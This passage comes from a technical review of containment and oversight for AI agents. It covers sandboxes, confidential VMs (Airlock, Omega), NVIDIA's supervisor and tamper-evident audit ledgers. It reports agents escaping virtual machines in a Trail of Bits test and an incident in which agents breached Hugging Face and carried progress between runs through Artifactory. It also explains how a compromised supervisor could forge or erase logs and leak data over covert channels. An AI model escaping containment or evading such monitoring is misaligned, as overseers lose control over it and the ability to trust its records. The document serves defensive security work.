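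The second-phase protections depend on where their components run. NVIDIA says only that operators can host the credential proxy so that an administrator inside the workspace does not get its secrets. Its profile for regulated companies places the proxy outside the virtual machine. If the proxy runs inside, an attacker with administrator rights may be able to read the secrets from its memory. Similarly, a signature on a policy reveals changes to the rules, but an attacker who controls the operating system could alter the program that checks the signature if it runs on that system.

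NVIDIA leaves responsibility for the host to the infrastructure provider. It offers optional confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a virtual machine's memory from the host. It has also designed Sentry, an optional watchdog that runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4. NVIDIA (2026) introduced Sentry and OpenShell together in response to the recent breakouts, arguing that agents need independent controls because existing ones had been insufficient.

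Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that the company told Reuters the combination could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. The company did not reproduce the breach to test this claim. A rule allowing agents to read from Artifactory but not write to it might have kept them from leaving files there. But the agents also exploited flaws in Artifactory, and a supervisor that lets an agent download packages may also let through a request that triggers such a flaw. The result would have depended on the rules for Artifactory and on whether the watchdog recognised the attack.

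### Are containers and ordinary virtual machines strong enough?

A supervisor outside the sandbox is only as safe as the barrier between them. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) argues that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer provide that barrier against an agent with strong hacking skills. A researcher at the security company asked an agent running a preview of GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of the kind of virtual machine the researcher normally used as a sandbox.

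Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but in the first the agent only froze the host machine by attacking a known flaw in its kernel. The researcher had no doubt that a revised attack would have worked. After a kernel update, the agent escaped through flaws in a networking library that the researcher's Linux distribution had not fixed. The researcher then rebuilt the virtualisation software from the latest source code, and the agent escaped again by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a time with little guidance.

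The test involved one researcher and one development machine, which ran an old Linux release with some processor protections switched off. The last escape did not rely on those protections being off, but one of its four flaws already had a fix that had not reached the distribution. The agent also started outside the virtual machine, with login access to it, so that a crash would not end the experiment. These conditions make the test a poor guide to how often agents would escape from a well-maintained server. They matter less to the main finding, because fully updated software would still have contained the other three flaws, which were previously unknown.

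The July incident offers some support from outside the laboratory. The agent that took over its host virtual machine on 9 July had escaped its sandbox but not the virtual machine itself. Abdollahi and colleagues also cite escapes from containers and virtual machines as a reason for their hardware-based design.

The argument for keeping these boundaries is that they stop many ordinary faults with little overhead. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* cites Firecracker's developers, who say their minimal microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory, so an operator can give each task a new microVM.

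Separating the agent from the harness and blocking its network access by default would have stopped two of Microsoft's four incidents, the screenshot upload and the homemade login. Stopping them didn't require a barrier that could withstand a skilled attacker. The other two, the memorised secret and the deallocated machine, happened through permitted routes, so even a perfect virtual machine would not have prevented them. Four incidents that Microsoft chose to publish are not enough to estimate what share of all faults such a boundary stops.

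Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) tests policy and isolation together. One of its deployments places an OpenShell sandbox inside a microVM, so that a network policy and a separate kernel both apply. In one attack, planted text is meant to make a coding agent send secrets to a server that the testers control. A separate kernel does not stop that attack if the network lets the data out. It protects against flaws in a shared kernel, which a network policy does not address.

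Anthropic also uses isolation boundaries of different strengths. According to Forkast, it uses containers with an extra layer between programs and the host's kernel for claude.ai, an operating-system sandbox for Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork. Two of the virtual machine's six isolation mechanisms sit outside its kernel so that they remain in place if an attacker gains administrator access inside it. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort on agent safety into this kind of containment, and says many of its most surprising security failures have also occurred there.

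The two sides agree on more than the title of the Trail of Bits article suggests. Trail of Bits recommends a minimal virtual machine such as Firecracker, and Microsoft's choice of microVMs and OpenShell's microVM option follow the same reasoning. When the agent attacked Firecracker, it crashed the host but did not escape, though the researcher thinks it might have with more time. The two sides disagree about ordinary containers and full-featured virtual machines, where the evidence favours Trail of Bits if the agent is skilled at hacking and has hours to work. For a less capable agent on a short task, an ordinary container may be a reasonable choice, provided that the supervisor and its credentials are on a different host from the agent.

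Trail of Bits also advises operators to update quickly, limit how long agents can run and start each task in a clean environment. Time limits and clean environments work only if agents cannot pass their progress on to later runs. OpenAI's agents passed theirs on through Artifactory.

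## Airlock: a supervisor in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine

An agent that escapes its virtual machine, as the one in Trail of Bits' test did, reaches the host (the operating system and hypervisor that run the computer's virtual machines). From there, it can reach a supervisor on the same host. *Airlock*, a November 2026 preprint by Abdollahi and colleagues, is designed to protect the supervisor even in that case. It puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines (cVMs), whose memory and processor state the hardware protects from the host. The prototype adapts OpenShell, with the agent and the broker in one cVM and the supervisor and the gateway in the other.

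### An agent that may control its own kernel

Airlock's threat model assumes that the agent may be hostile from the start, or that an attacker may take it over later, for example through planted text. The agent may then break out of its sandbox and run any code in its cVM, including in the kernel. The host may also be malicious and may collude with the agent.

Abdollahi and colleagues trust the following:

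- the processor and Arm's firmware, including their own extensions to it
- everything in the supervisor's cVM, which means its Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines, the programs that serve the agent's files and connections, and the audit service
- the user who chooses the policy, and the authenticated path by which policies and credentials arrive
- the person or program that checks the attestation evidence and knows what software to expect

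Airlock treats everything in the agent's cVM as untrusted. It repeats OpenShell's file check in the supervisor's cVM, so the file policy no longer depends on the broker.

Under these assumptions, the researchers promise that the file and network policies keep working after the agent has taken over its cVM, and that the agent never sees the user's real credentials. The second promise holds even if the agent reaches the network by a route that bypasses the supervisor, but it covers only the credentials that the supervisor keeps. OpenAI's agents found the Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, so Airlock would not have kept the agents from getting them once the agents had reached the internet.

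### Where the supervisor can run

The researchers compare three placements, which differ in whose compromise domain contains the supervisor:

| Where the supervisor runs | What a hostile agent controls after taking over the kernel it runs on | What a hostile host controls |
|---|---|---|
| On the host, outside the sandbox | With containers, the host and the supervisor, because they share that kernel; with a virtual machine, only that machine until the agent also breaks into the host | The agent and the supervisor |
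| In the agent's cVM | The supervisor with its credentials, rules and local records | Neither, though it can delay or stop both |
| In a separate cVM | The agent's cVM | Neither, though it can delay or stop both |

Putting both in one cVM protects a customer from a dishonest cloud provider but does little to protect against the agent, which caused the trouble in July 2026.

A single cVM can have internal barriers, however. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents and their supervisor in one cVM and separates them with the privilege levels of AMD processors. A monitor runs at level 0, the most privileged, where it measures the software at start-up and sets the memory permissions of the other levels. Linux, the policy engine and the program that starts the agents run at level 1. The agents run at level 2 and have to go through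 level 1 to call a tool, write to disk or send a message to another agent.

The policy engine at level 1 decides on the agents' requests, so an agent that breaks into that level gains control of the rules and of the other agents in the cVM. The monitor at level 0 would still protect its own measurements, but it doesn't check tool calls. On paper, Omega's supervisor is therefore safer than one that shares a kernel with the agent at the same privilege level, but less safe than one in a separate cVM.

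The prototype that Bodea and colleagues evaluated does not yet isolate the levels from each other. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time of a task. They tested five kinds of attack in which planted text was meant to make an agent misuse its tools. The policies blocked all five, in one case by requiring the user's confirmation. The tools were mock-ups written for the test, so the result is evidence about the policies but does not show whether an agent could reach the policy engine.

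Omega's agents share a cVM to reduce startup time and memory use. In the Omega paper's measurements, a cVM took about 18 seconds to start, and Omega started an agent 181 times faster. It also needed about a tenth of the memory of a design with one cVM per agent. AMD's technology supports only about 500 cVMs on a server. Airlock uses two for each agent, so a server with the same limit could run about 250 agents.

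Omega's policies can also control individual tool calls based on their arguments, which Airlock's cannot. For example, a rule can allow an agent's first purchase and block its second. Airlock's supervisor monitors files, destinations and types of web request. Abdollahi and colleagues regard checks on tool calls as an addition to their design.

### Memory that the host cannot read

Airlock depends on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The processor labels every 4 KB block of memory and denies the host access to blocks that belong to cVMs, which Arm calls "realms". The host still allocates memory and processor time, but trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) checks the host's requests.

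The RMM also keeps the cVMs apart. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, point out that this separation consists entirely of firmware checks, so they could change it without new hardware. A flaw in the RMM could therefore expose one cVM to another.

Normally, a cVM's memory is either private or visible to the host, so two cVMs can exchange secrets only by encrypting them and passing them through memory that the host can read. *CAEC* introduced memory that two cVMs can share but the host cannot access. On an emulated platform, messages sent this way took 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than messages encrypted with OpenSSL, a common encryption library. In a later test with different encryption settings, *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that messages arrived 2.5 to 14.5 times sooner. The size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on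 the encryption being replaced.

*Sharing is caring* adds channel policies to control memory sharing. Each cVM gives the RMM a policy that lists the memory it may share, the other cVMs it may share that memory with, and what it may pass to the host. In Airlock, each policy identifies the other cVM by a hash of its initial software and settings. If the two policies agree, the RMM gives the cVMs their shared memory. It also removes any memory that the agent's cVM shared with the host while starting, and prevents it from sharing more. After that, neither the agent's kernel nor the host can change the channel policy.

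A cVM runs without these restrictions until it has handed over its channel policy. The agent should not be able to exploit this period, because its cVM gets its file system through the shared memory and so cannot load the agent's program before the restrictions apply.

Academic conferences have accepted the papers on shared memory and channel policies. *Airlock*, which combines them with OpenShell, is still a preprint.

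### Signals that the host cannot forge

The two cVMs must also notify each other of new data in the shared memory. Virtual machines usually send such signals through the host, which could forge them or gain information from their timing. In Airlock, the RMM delivers them instead. It reserves one slot in the registers that hold a virtual machine's pending interrupts, hides that slot from the host and rejects any attempt by the host to fill it.

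The host still controls when each machine runs, so it can delay the response to a signal. With Arm's current interrupt hardware, it can also detect that a signal is on its way. Airlock relies on the next version, GICv5, to hide this.

### What attestation covers

A remote party can check this arrangement through attestation. The RMM signs a statement that includes the channel policy and a hash of the software that the supervisor's cVM started with. The statement shows which agent cVM belongs to the supervisor, that only these two machines share the memory, and that the agent's cVM can't share memory with the host. It can't show whether an attacker has taken over the supervisor's software since it started.

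It also leaves out the user's rules about files and destinations. Al Sadi and colleagues intend the channels to stay fixed while trusted programs update the rules for the traffic on them. If someone changes the coding agent's rule from "the registry" to "any host", the channel policy stays the same and the attestation still passes. A verifier must therefore also read Airlock's audit log, which records each policy the supervisor loads.

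### One file read

When the coding agent opens a test file in the payment library, it reads from a folder that the supervisor's cVM provides. The folder looks like a disk to the agent's cVM, which has no disk of its own.

1. The sandbox's own file rules check the path, as in ordinary OpenShell.
2. The agent's kernel writes a request into the shared memory, adds an empty buffer for the answer and signals the supervisor's cVM.
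3. A file service there passes the request to a policy engine, which compares the path and the user with its rules. It refuses requests from any user whom no rule names.
4. If the engine agrees, the file service reads the file, copies the data into the buffer and signals back. It does not follow links that lead out of the folder.

An agent that has taken over its kernel can skip the first check but still has to pass the one in step 3.

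That second check has limits, some of which the researchers accept for speed. The agent's kernel keeps copies of files it has read, so the agent may be able to reread them without involving the policy engine, though this reveals nothing new to the agent. The engine also decides on a file's access rights when the agent opens it and keeps them until the file is closed. If an operator narrows the file policy, the agent may therefore still be able to write to a file it opened earlier.

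A more serious limit is that the engine knows who sent a request only from what the agent's kernel reports. Airlock comes with base rules, some of which apply to administrator processes in the agent's cVM. The user's file policy adds narrower rules, but only for the account that the sandbox uses. An agent that controls the kernel could therefore make its requests appear to come from an administrator, and the engine would apply only the base rules to them. Abdollahi and colleagues state that the file policy remains effective after a complete takeover of the agent's cVM, but by their own description of the engine, this is true of the user's policy only if the base rules are just as narrow.

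### One network request

The agent now needs its package from the company's registry. The broker passes the request to the supervisor, which checks it and adds the real token, as in ordinary OpenShell. In Airlock, the request reaches the supervisor through the shared memory, and the supervisor sends it out over a network card that the host has assigned to the supervisor's cVM.

An agent that takes over the broker or the kernel still can't get past the supervisor's check. The supervisor also opens the connection to the broker itself and accepts no incoming connections from the agent's cVM, which leaves the agent fewer ways to attack it.

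### How small is the trusted computing base?

Abdollahi and colleagues set out to build isolation with a small TCB. Their own additions are fairly small. The signals take 629 lines in the RMM, and the line counts they give for new programs in the supervisor's cVM add up to 8,830. But the threat model trusts everything in that cVM, and much of it is existing software:

| Trusted part | Size | What a hostile agent can send it |
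|---|---|---|
| RMM | About 29,000 lines before the extensions | Calls from the kernel of the agent's cVM |
| Linux kernel in the supervisor's cVM | A full kernel | Socket data, which it processes directly by default |
| File service and file policy engine | 2,201 and 552 lines | File requests |
| OpenShell's supervisor | Existing software, not in the count | Connection requests and their contents |

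The RMM figure comes from *CAEC*, in which Abdollahi and colleagues extended the same release. The channel policies of Al Sadi and colleagues add 3,723 lines.

This base does not meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis, because Linux alone is far larger than the operating system he judged too big to analyze fully. Zheng and Yang's core is much shorter and comes closer to his standard, but it also needs an operating system to run on.

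The better argument for Airlock is that a hostile agent can reach little of this code. A program in a container can make many kinds of calls to the host's kernel, whereas Airlock's agent has only two devices, one for files and one for sockets, and a few firmware calls.

Airlock's default way of processing socket data weakens this argument. The researchers wrote a program for this task in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, but by default Airlock uses the kernel in the supervisor's cVM because it was faster on their board. Data from a hostile agent therefore goes directly to the kernel that the supervisor and its credentials depend on.

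Trail of Bits' test showed that code serving a virtual machine's devices is a plausible target. A flaw in such code can give an attacker access to the host of an ordinary virtual machine. In Airlock, a flaw in the file or socket code could give the attacker the supervisor's cVM, including the policy and the credentials. *CAEC* doesn't address this risk because it leaves hardening the protocols between cVMs out of scope.

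The examples in *Sharing is caring* suggest a way to reduce the damage. Al Sadi and colleagues give the network gateway its own cVM and put the language model and its output filter in others. Airlock's developers could separate the file service from the supervisor in the same way. A flaw in the file service would then no longer expose the credentials, but each agent would need a third cVM.

### What the separation costs

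No commercial processor with Arm's CCA was available when the researchers built Airlock, so they tested it on two substitutes. They used QEMU, an emulator that imitates CCA but not its speed, to check that the design works. They measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a development board whose processor lacks CCA, using software to imitate the switches between the host and the cVMs.

For most measurements, the baseline was a single cVM that held both the agent and the supervisor. The figures therefore measure the overhead of separating the two and exclude that of confidential computing itself. Both set-ups had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory in total, which Airlock divided between two virtual machines.

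| Measurement | Baseline | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two cVMs, median | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and echo | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256 KB message and echo | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | One cVM | 51 to 70% lower |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | One cVM | Throughput 35% lower; median delay 2.5 times as long |
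| Agent task, end to end | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (up 7%) |
| Local system time per task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (up 33%) |

The signalling test compared two ways of connecting separate cVMs over 50,000 rounds. The two-machine design was faster when it bypassed the host.

The loss of socket throughput may matter less than it seems on this board, because even the slowest transfer reached 4.1 gigabits per second and the board's network card handles 2.5. The card would probably limit a large download before the socket did. On a server with a faster card, the socket could become the bottleneck.

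The preprint's summary reports a file performance loss of under 15%, but that figure excludes forced writes. When a program calls `fsync`, the agent's cVM has to send the data to the supervisor's cVM and wait until the disk has stored it. Databases call `fsync` often, so an agent that works with a local database may slow down noticeably. Reads from the kernel's file cache were within 1% of the baseline.

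For the agent tasks, the researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They chose 12 tasks from a public benchmark and ran each six times in each set-up, with Airlock's audit log switched off. Local system time, which covers shell commands, file access and the agent program's own work, rose by a third. Users would notice less of this slowdown because the agent spent more than 70% of its time waiting for the model. They would notice more of it with a faster model.

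The 7% figure is uncertain because the agent did not take the same steps each time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner with Airlock, but only because the agent happened to take fewer steps. On network tasks, the agent took more steps with Airlock, which explains part of a 57% rise in local system time. Measuring local system time per step removes most of this effect, and that time rose by 28% over all tasks. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

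They expect the overhead to be lower on real CCA hardware, mainly because disks and network cards could then alert the supervisor's cVM without going through the host. Nobody can test this until the hardware is available.

### What Airlock leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and denial of service. The host can stop the supervisor at any time, but the agent then loses its files and network, so the system fails closed.

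Airlock limits covert channels, which are hidden ways for two cooperating parties to pass data, but does not eliminate them. The agent's cVM still hands control to the host when it uses certain emulated device registers. If the host is colluding with the agent, the agent could encode the payment library's source code in the values it writes to those registers or in the timing of the writes. The network policy would not apply, because no connection opens. The agent and host could also communicate through their effects on shared processor hardware. The researchers did not measure how much data could leak in these ways.

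Of Airlock's exclusions, the misuse of permitted services matters most for the July 2026 incident. An Airlock supervisor would also have let the agents reach Artifactory if its rules had allowed those connections, and the separate cVM would have made no difference.

The evidence for Airlock's security consists of arguments from its design. The preprint reports no attempt by anyone to break into the supervisor's cVM. Al Sadi and colleagues did use a model checker to test whether particular channel policies leave a path to the host, but this covers the policies and not the code that enforces them. An attack on the development board would not test the hardware boundary, because the board has none. But the file service, socket code and policy engines already run on the emulator, and an outside team could attack them there.

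Most cloud cVMs run on AMD or Intel processors, and moving Airlock to either would need the manufacturer's cooperation. *CAEC* found no hardware obstacle to shared protected memory on Intel's processors, although Intel would have to change its trusted firmware. AMD's hardware allows each protected block of memory only one owner. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that on AMD the supervisor could run inside the agent's cVM at a higher privilege level, roughly as in Omega. They also consider moving the supervisor's work to a separate processor such as the BlueField-4, on which NVIDIA runs Sentry.

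## Airlock's ledger: audit records that outlast a compromised supervisor

An attacker who takes over the confidential virtual machine (cVM) that holds Airlock's supervisor also controls any audit records stored there. Abdollahi and colleagues concede that such an attacker decides what the agent may do from then on, but want investigators to be able to trust the records from before the takeover. They therefore added a ledger, a program in the same cVM that copies its records to an append-only service outside the machine, a process called anchoring.

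### Hash chains and Merkle roots

The ledger uses SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value, so the value serves as a fingerprint of the data.

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it. If rᵢ is the content of record number i and H is SHA-256, then:

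hᵢ = H(i, rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the coding agent reads a file of customer data and then connects to the package registry. The supervisor writes four records:

| Number | Record | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supervisor loads the rule "registry only" | h₁ = H(1, r₁) |
| 2 | The agent reads the customer file | h₂ = H(2, r₂, h₁) |
| 3 | The agent asks for a connection to the registry | h₃ = H(3, r₃, h₂) |
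| 4 | A connection to the registry leaves the machine | h₄ = H(4, r₄, h₃) |

Editing record 2 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value used to compute h₃. Deleting or moving record 2 also breaks the chain. No later record refers to record 4, so a verifier can detect its deletion only if it already has h₄, the head of the chain.

A Merkle root condenses the same records into one value by hashing them in pairs:

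a = H(h₁, h₂)  
b = H(h₃, h₄)  
root = H(a, b)

Changing, deleting or reordering any of the four records produces a different root. The root also lets an operator prove that one record belongs to the set without showing the others. To prove record 3, the operator hands over that record with h₂, h₄ and a. The verifier computes h₃, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the known root. The proof grows slowly as records are added, and for 1,000 records the verifier needs about ten hashes from the tree. An outside auditor could check the registry connection this way without learning the name of the customer file.

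Neither structure contains a secret, so an attacker who controls the supervisor can delete record 2, renumber the rest, and recompute every later hash and the root. The forged chain will pass every check. Signing the chain doesn't help if the signing key is on the same machine. The hashes are evidence against such an attacker only if somebody else holds a copy of the root or the chain head.

### What Airlock records

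The records in the example match the four kinds that Airlock's ledger keeps:

- policies: each network or file policy that the supervisor or the file policy engine loads, with its hash
- file decisions: each file request and the engine's answer
- connections: each new connection that the sandbox opens, with its destination
- egress: each connection and each DNS query (a lookup of a host's address) that leaves the supervisor's cVM

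Unlike the attestation evidence, the policy records show which rules were in force for each decision. The connection and egress records overlap so that an investigator can compare what the sandbox requested with what left the machine.

The ledger records only metadata for outgoing network traffic and nothing for incoming traffic. In the example, it would show that the agent read the customer file and then contacted the registry, but not whether the upload contained customer data. For files, the ledger records every creation, renaming and deletion, but it combines reads and writes into one record per open file because a routine step such as unpacking a container image would otherwise produce a very large number of records.

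### Anchoring the records

Airlock's ledger groups records into windows of up to two seconds by default. For each window, it computes a Merkle root and writes one entry to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The entry identifies the sandbox and the current boot (the period since the supervisor's cVM last started). It also contains the range of record numbers, the root, the chain head and as many of the records as fit. The service returns a signed receipt, which Airlock stores with the window.

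Airlock sends one entry per window, so a burst of activity does not multiply the traffic to Azure. Several entries can be on their way at once, so a slow reply does not delay the next window.

Airlock writes a heartbeat record every ten seconds, even when the agent does nothing, so that a verifier can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped anchoring. The verifier cannot tell why a heartbeat is missing, because an attack, a cVM suspended by its host and a network fault all look the same from outside.

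This arrangement depends on the Azure service. Abdollahi and colleagues, half of whom work at Microsoft, assume that the service is append-only, that its receipts are genuine and that the verifier sees its current contents. By the membership test, the service therefore belongs to the TCB for a policy about keeping audit records, but not for the file and network policies, since it could not widen either even if it misbehaved.

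The service accepts entries only from the holder of a private key, whose certificate the operator registers once. A valid entry therefore identifies the key used to write it, but not the software that used the key. To link the key to the software, the supervisor's cVM puts separate hashes of the key's certificate and the boot identifier into its attestation token when it starts. The ledger writes the token as the first record of its chain, and every later entry names the same boot. An attacker cannot make a forged chain pass as genuine by copying a real token to its start, because the forged entries would come from a different key or name a different boot.

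A verifier can then follow the evidence from the hardware's signature to a single connection. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that checks whether a request comes from an agent confined by Airlock under a known policy.

### What survives if the local records are gone

If an attacker takes over the supervisor's cVM, obtains the key and deletes every local record, the entries at Azure remain. However, the service limits each entry to 8 KiB, and records beyond that limit survive only as a count for each component that produced them.

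A verifier can recompute the root from the Azure entry alone if all of the window's records fit in it. The root also commits to any records that don't fit, but it doesn't reveal their contents. The preprint gives no typical record size, but if each record took 200 bytes, an entry would hold about 40. An agent producing 100 records a second would generate 200 records in a two-second window, so the contents of about 160 would be lost. Below about 20 records a second, everything would fit.

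An operator could avoid this loss by sending a full copy of the records to a second store. Investigators could check that copy against the roots at Azure, so they would detect any tampering with the second store too.

### Why connections wait and file accesses do not

Airlock opens a new HTTPS connection only after Azure has confirmed the window that contains the connection's record. To shorten the wait, the ledger closes that window immediately instead of letting it run for two seconds. Abdollahi and colleagues justify the wait because nobody can undo a connection. If the agent uploads customer data to the registry, the operator can delete the package later but can't retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.

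File accesses are far more numerous, so they go ahead immediately and their records follow with the next window. The busiest test run made 236,000 file requests. If each had waited in turn for Azure's median response time of 213 milliseconds, the run would have taken about 14 hours longer.

Whether an action can be undone does not fully explain whether Airlock makes it wait. Deleting the only copy of a file cannot be undone, but it does not wait. Plain HTTP requests and DNS queries can carry data out of the machine, yet Airlock lets them leave before Azure has confirmed their records. An operator can forbid plain HTTP in the network policy, but DNS queries would still not wait. The wait also applies only to opening a connection, so an agent can read a file and send it over an already open connection before Azure has the record of the read.

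The 8 KiB limit also weakens the claim by Abdollahi and colleagues that no new HTTPS connection escapes the record. The entry takes records in order until it is full, and the connection's record arrives just as the window closes, so in a busy window that record may be left out. Its hash would still contribute to the root, but if the attacker later deleted the local copy, the Azure entry would not show which host the agent had contacted.

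### How many records an attacker could erase

The number of unprotected records at the moment of a takeover depends on how many records the agent produces per second (r), the length of the window (w) and Azure's response time (d):

worst case = r × (w + d)  
average = r × (w/2 + d)

If an agent produces 100 records a second, with two-second windows and a response time of 0.213 seconds, a takeover could lose at most 100 × 2.213, or about 221 records. This would happen just before Azure confirms a window, when that window's 200 records and the 21 that followed are all unconfirmed. A takeover at a random moment would lose about 121 records on average. Some entries already on their way may still reach Azure, which would reduce the loss.

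Half-second windows would cut the worst case to about 71 records but require four times as many entries. Each additional second of delay in the reply exposes another 100 records. If the Azure service were unreachable for ten minutes, new HTTPS connections would stop but file accesses would continue, so the same agent, working only on files, could build up 60,000 unprotected records.

Losing even two seconds of records can matter a great deal, because the last records before a takeover are the most likely to describe the attack.

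### What the ledger costs

Abdollahi and colleagues repeated their benchmark of 12 agent tasks with the ledger switched on:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average wait for each new HTTPS connection | 259 milliseconds |
| New HTTPS connections per task | 14.6 |
| Delay from these waits, per task | 3.8 seconds |
| Delay from recording file accesses, per task | 0.07 seconds |
| Mean task time | 95.0 seconds, up from 91.4 |

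The ledger increases task time by 4%. Airlock with its ledger is about 11% slower than unmodified OpenShell. Most of the wait is Azure's response time, so the delay will vary with the connection to the service. Most of the HTTPS connections were calls to the language model. An agent program that kept its connection to the model open would wait less often, but the ledger would then contain fewer separate records of those calls.

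### Microsoft's toolkit: a queue that drops the oldest events

Microsoft has made nearly the opposite choice in its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks and records agents' actions. The *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft dated May 2025, requires that recording never delay a decision. The toolkit puts events into a queue, which holds 1,024 by default, and a background process sends them in batches to outside log systems. When the queue is full, the toolkit must drop the oldest event to make room for the new one.

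Microsoft's *OTel BatchSpanProcessor Pattern for Event Sink* gives the reasons: delivery should not slow down policy decisions, the queue should not use unlimited memory, and one failing log system should not block the others.

After five failed deliveries in a row, the toolkit stops sending events for 60 seconds. Microsoft's *ADR-0020*, the record of that design decision, mentions queue overflow as one of the dangers of repeated failures. A queue of 1,024 events can hold a minute's events only if the agents produce no more than 17 a second. At 100 a second, 6,000 events arrive during the pause, and about 5,000 never reach the outside system.

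The toolkit can also write audit entries to a local file, so a copy may survive there. But it must handle a failed write without raising an error to the program that requested it, so a full disk doesn't stop the agent.

Microsoft lists the dropping rule among its defences against an attacker who floods the log to exhaust storage or hide real events. The rule protects memory, but it discards the earliest events first, and those may show how an incident began. The toolkit must count dropped events, but the specification only recommends publishing the count.

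The toolkit's hash chain might not reveal such a loss. Its central collector adds each event to the chain when it arrives, so the chain stays intact if an event never arrives. The specification says that sequential entry numbers help reveal gaps, but it defines the entry's identifier as a random string. Airlock numbers its records, and each Azure entry includes the range of numbers it covers.

Microsoft's *ADR-0017* explains that the company chose a hash chain because an ordinary log file can be changed without anyone noticing. It rejected blockchains as too complex and too slow, since it wanted to add less than a millisecond to each decision. The specification permits anchoring the chain in an outside service, but the current version does not do this, so an attacker who controls the machine that holds the chain can rewrite all of it.

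Some edits take less work because the hash leaves out several fields. Microsoft acknowledges that the hash omits the approver's identity and the policy version, and plans to include both in version 1.1. The list of hashed fields also leaves out the policy decision and the rule that produced it, so somebody could change the recorded decision from "deny" to "allow" without breaking the chain.

Microsoft's concern about delay applies only if actions have to wait for anchoring. Airlock queues the record of a file request in about a microsecond and contacts Azure later. The toolkit could anchor its chain the same way and keep its decisions fast.

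### HCP: a log in memory

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) presents HCP, a prototype runtime that checks an agent's tool calls against explicit grants. HCP keeps its audit log in memory, and Liu states that the log is neither durable nor tamper-evident. A restart erases it, and an attacker who takes over the process can edit it.

The log also grows without limit. After 1,000 test workflows, HCP held 10,003 audit entries and 2,000 task records. Its memory use had risen by 7.7 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for a simpler access checker that Liu built as a baseline. Liu notes that a real deployment would have to export or expire this data, which the prototype does not do.

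The log was adequate for Liu's experiments, which tested whether HCP recorded the reasons for its refusals. For each of 18 scripted attacks, HCP had to record the caller, operation, resource, decision and reason, and a record from an earlier request did not count. HCP blocked all 18 attacks and left a sufficient record of each. It left sufficient records for only 21 of 25 legitimate workflows, because some routine successful exchanges produced no detailed record.

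In another test, Liu removed the audit code and ran the attacks again. HCP still stopped all of them, because its decisions do not depend on its audit log. The drawback in a deployed system is that the agent can keep working normally after recording has stopped, so the operator needs a separate signal such as Airlock's heartbeat.

### Stopping the agent or losing records

When the log is unavailable, the supervisor can hold the agent's actions back or let them proceed without a reliable record.

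The main argument for stopping is that an attacker may have caused the outage. If the supervisor carries on, anyone who can block the log can act without leaving evidence. Sharma and Shah's architecture refuses actions with outside effects during a log outage. Some operators must also account for particular actions, as a hospital may have to for disclosures of patient data, and a missing record can itself be a violation.

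The argument for carrying on is that a failed or blocked log should not halt every agent. Stopping can also do harm, since an agent that repairs cloud services is most useful during an outage, which may also have taken down the log.

According to Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the toolkit blocks an action when it can't evaluate a policy, but lets actions proceed when it can't deliver their audit records. Letting them proceed is reasonable if engineers use the log to study performance, but harder to defend if the log is compliance evidence, which is the purpose Microsoft gives for the hash chain.

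Airlock's division is more convincing than either rule applied to everything, because waiting adds about a quarter of a second to a new connection but would have made the busiest test run impractical if applied to every file request. Stopping is the safer default for actions that nobody can undo, since an operator can usually repeat a delayed task but may never be able to reconstruct an unrecorded transfer. A buffer is usually enough for reads inside the sandbox, but it should have a limit at which the supervisor stops the agent instead of discarding records. Abdollahi and colleagues describe no such limit for file accesses.

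### What a log cannot prove

An attacker who has taken over Airlock's supervisor holds the signing key and controls the programs that produce the records. The attacker can't change the entries already at Azure but can add false ones, including heartbeats, that pass every check. The chain doesn't mark when the takeover happened, so an investigator needs evidence from another system, such as the registry's own log, to tell where the reliable records end. OpenAI and Hugging Face similarly compared details from their separate systems to establish what had happened in July 2026.

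Records from before the takeover can also name the wrong user or process, because a hostile kernel in the agent's cVM can misreport who made a file request.

No log can show what an agent intended. An agent that reads a customer file and then connects to the registry may be preparing test data for the operator, following planted instructions or stealing the data. Airlock would write the same four records in each case. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude intent from their guarantees and do not promise a complete trace of the agent's computations.

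Approvals have a similar limit. Liu points out that a valid approval can show that a response belongs to a particular request and that nobody has altered it, but not that a person read the request before approving it.

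## Kubernetes, etcd and ShieldFS: policy state through crashes and restores

Anchoring preserves the records of what an agent did, but a supervisor can still lose a revocation in a crash or load an old set of rules after a repair. The agent designs described so far give this problem little attention. Zheng and Yang, for example, keep their ledger of used permits in memory. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, has had to deal with the problem for years because its control plane also acts on stored policy. The developers of its store, etcd, have published an account of a serious failure.

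### One store for the whole cluster

People and programs change a Kubernetes cluster through its API server, which checks whether they are allowed to and saves permitted changes in etcd, a key-value database. The database holds all of the cluster's data, including the rules about who may change what.

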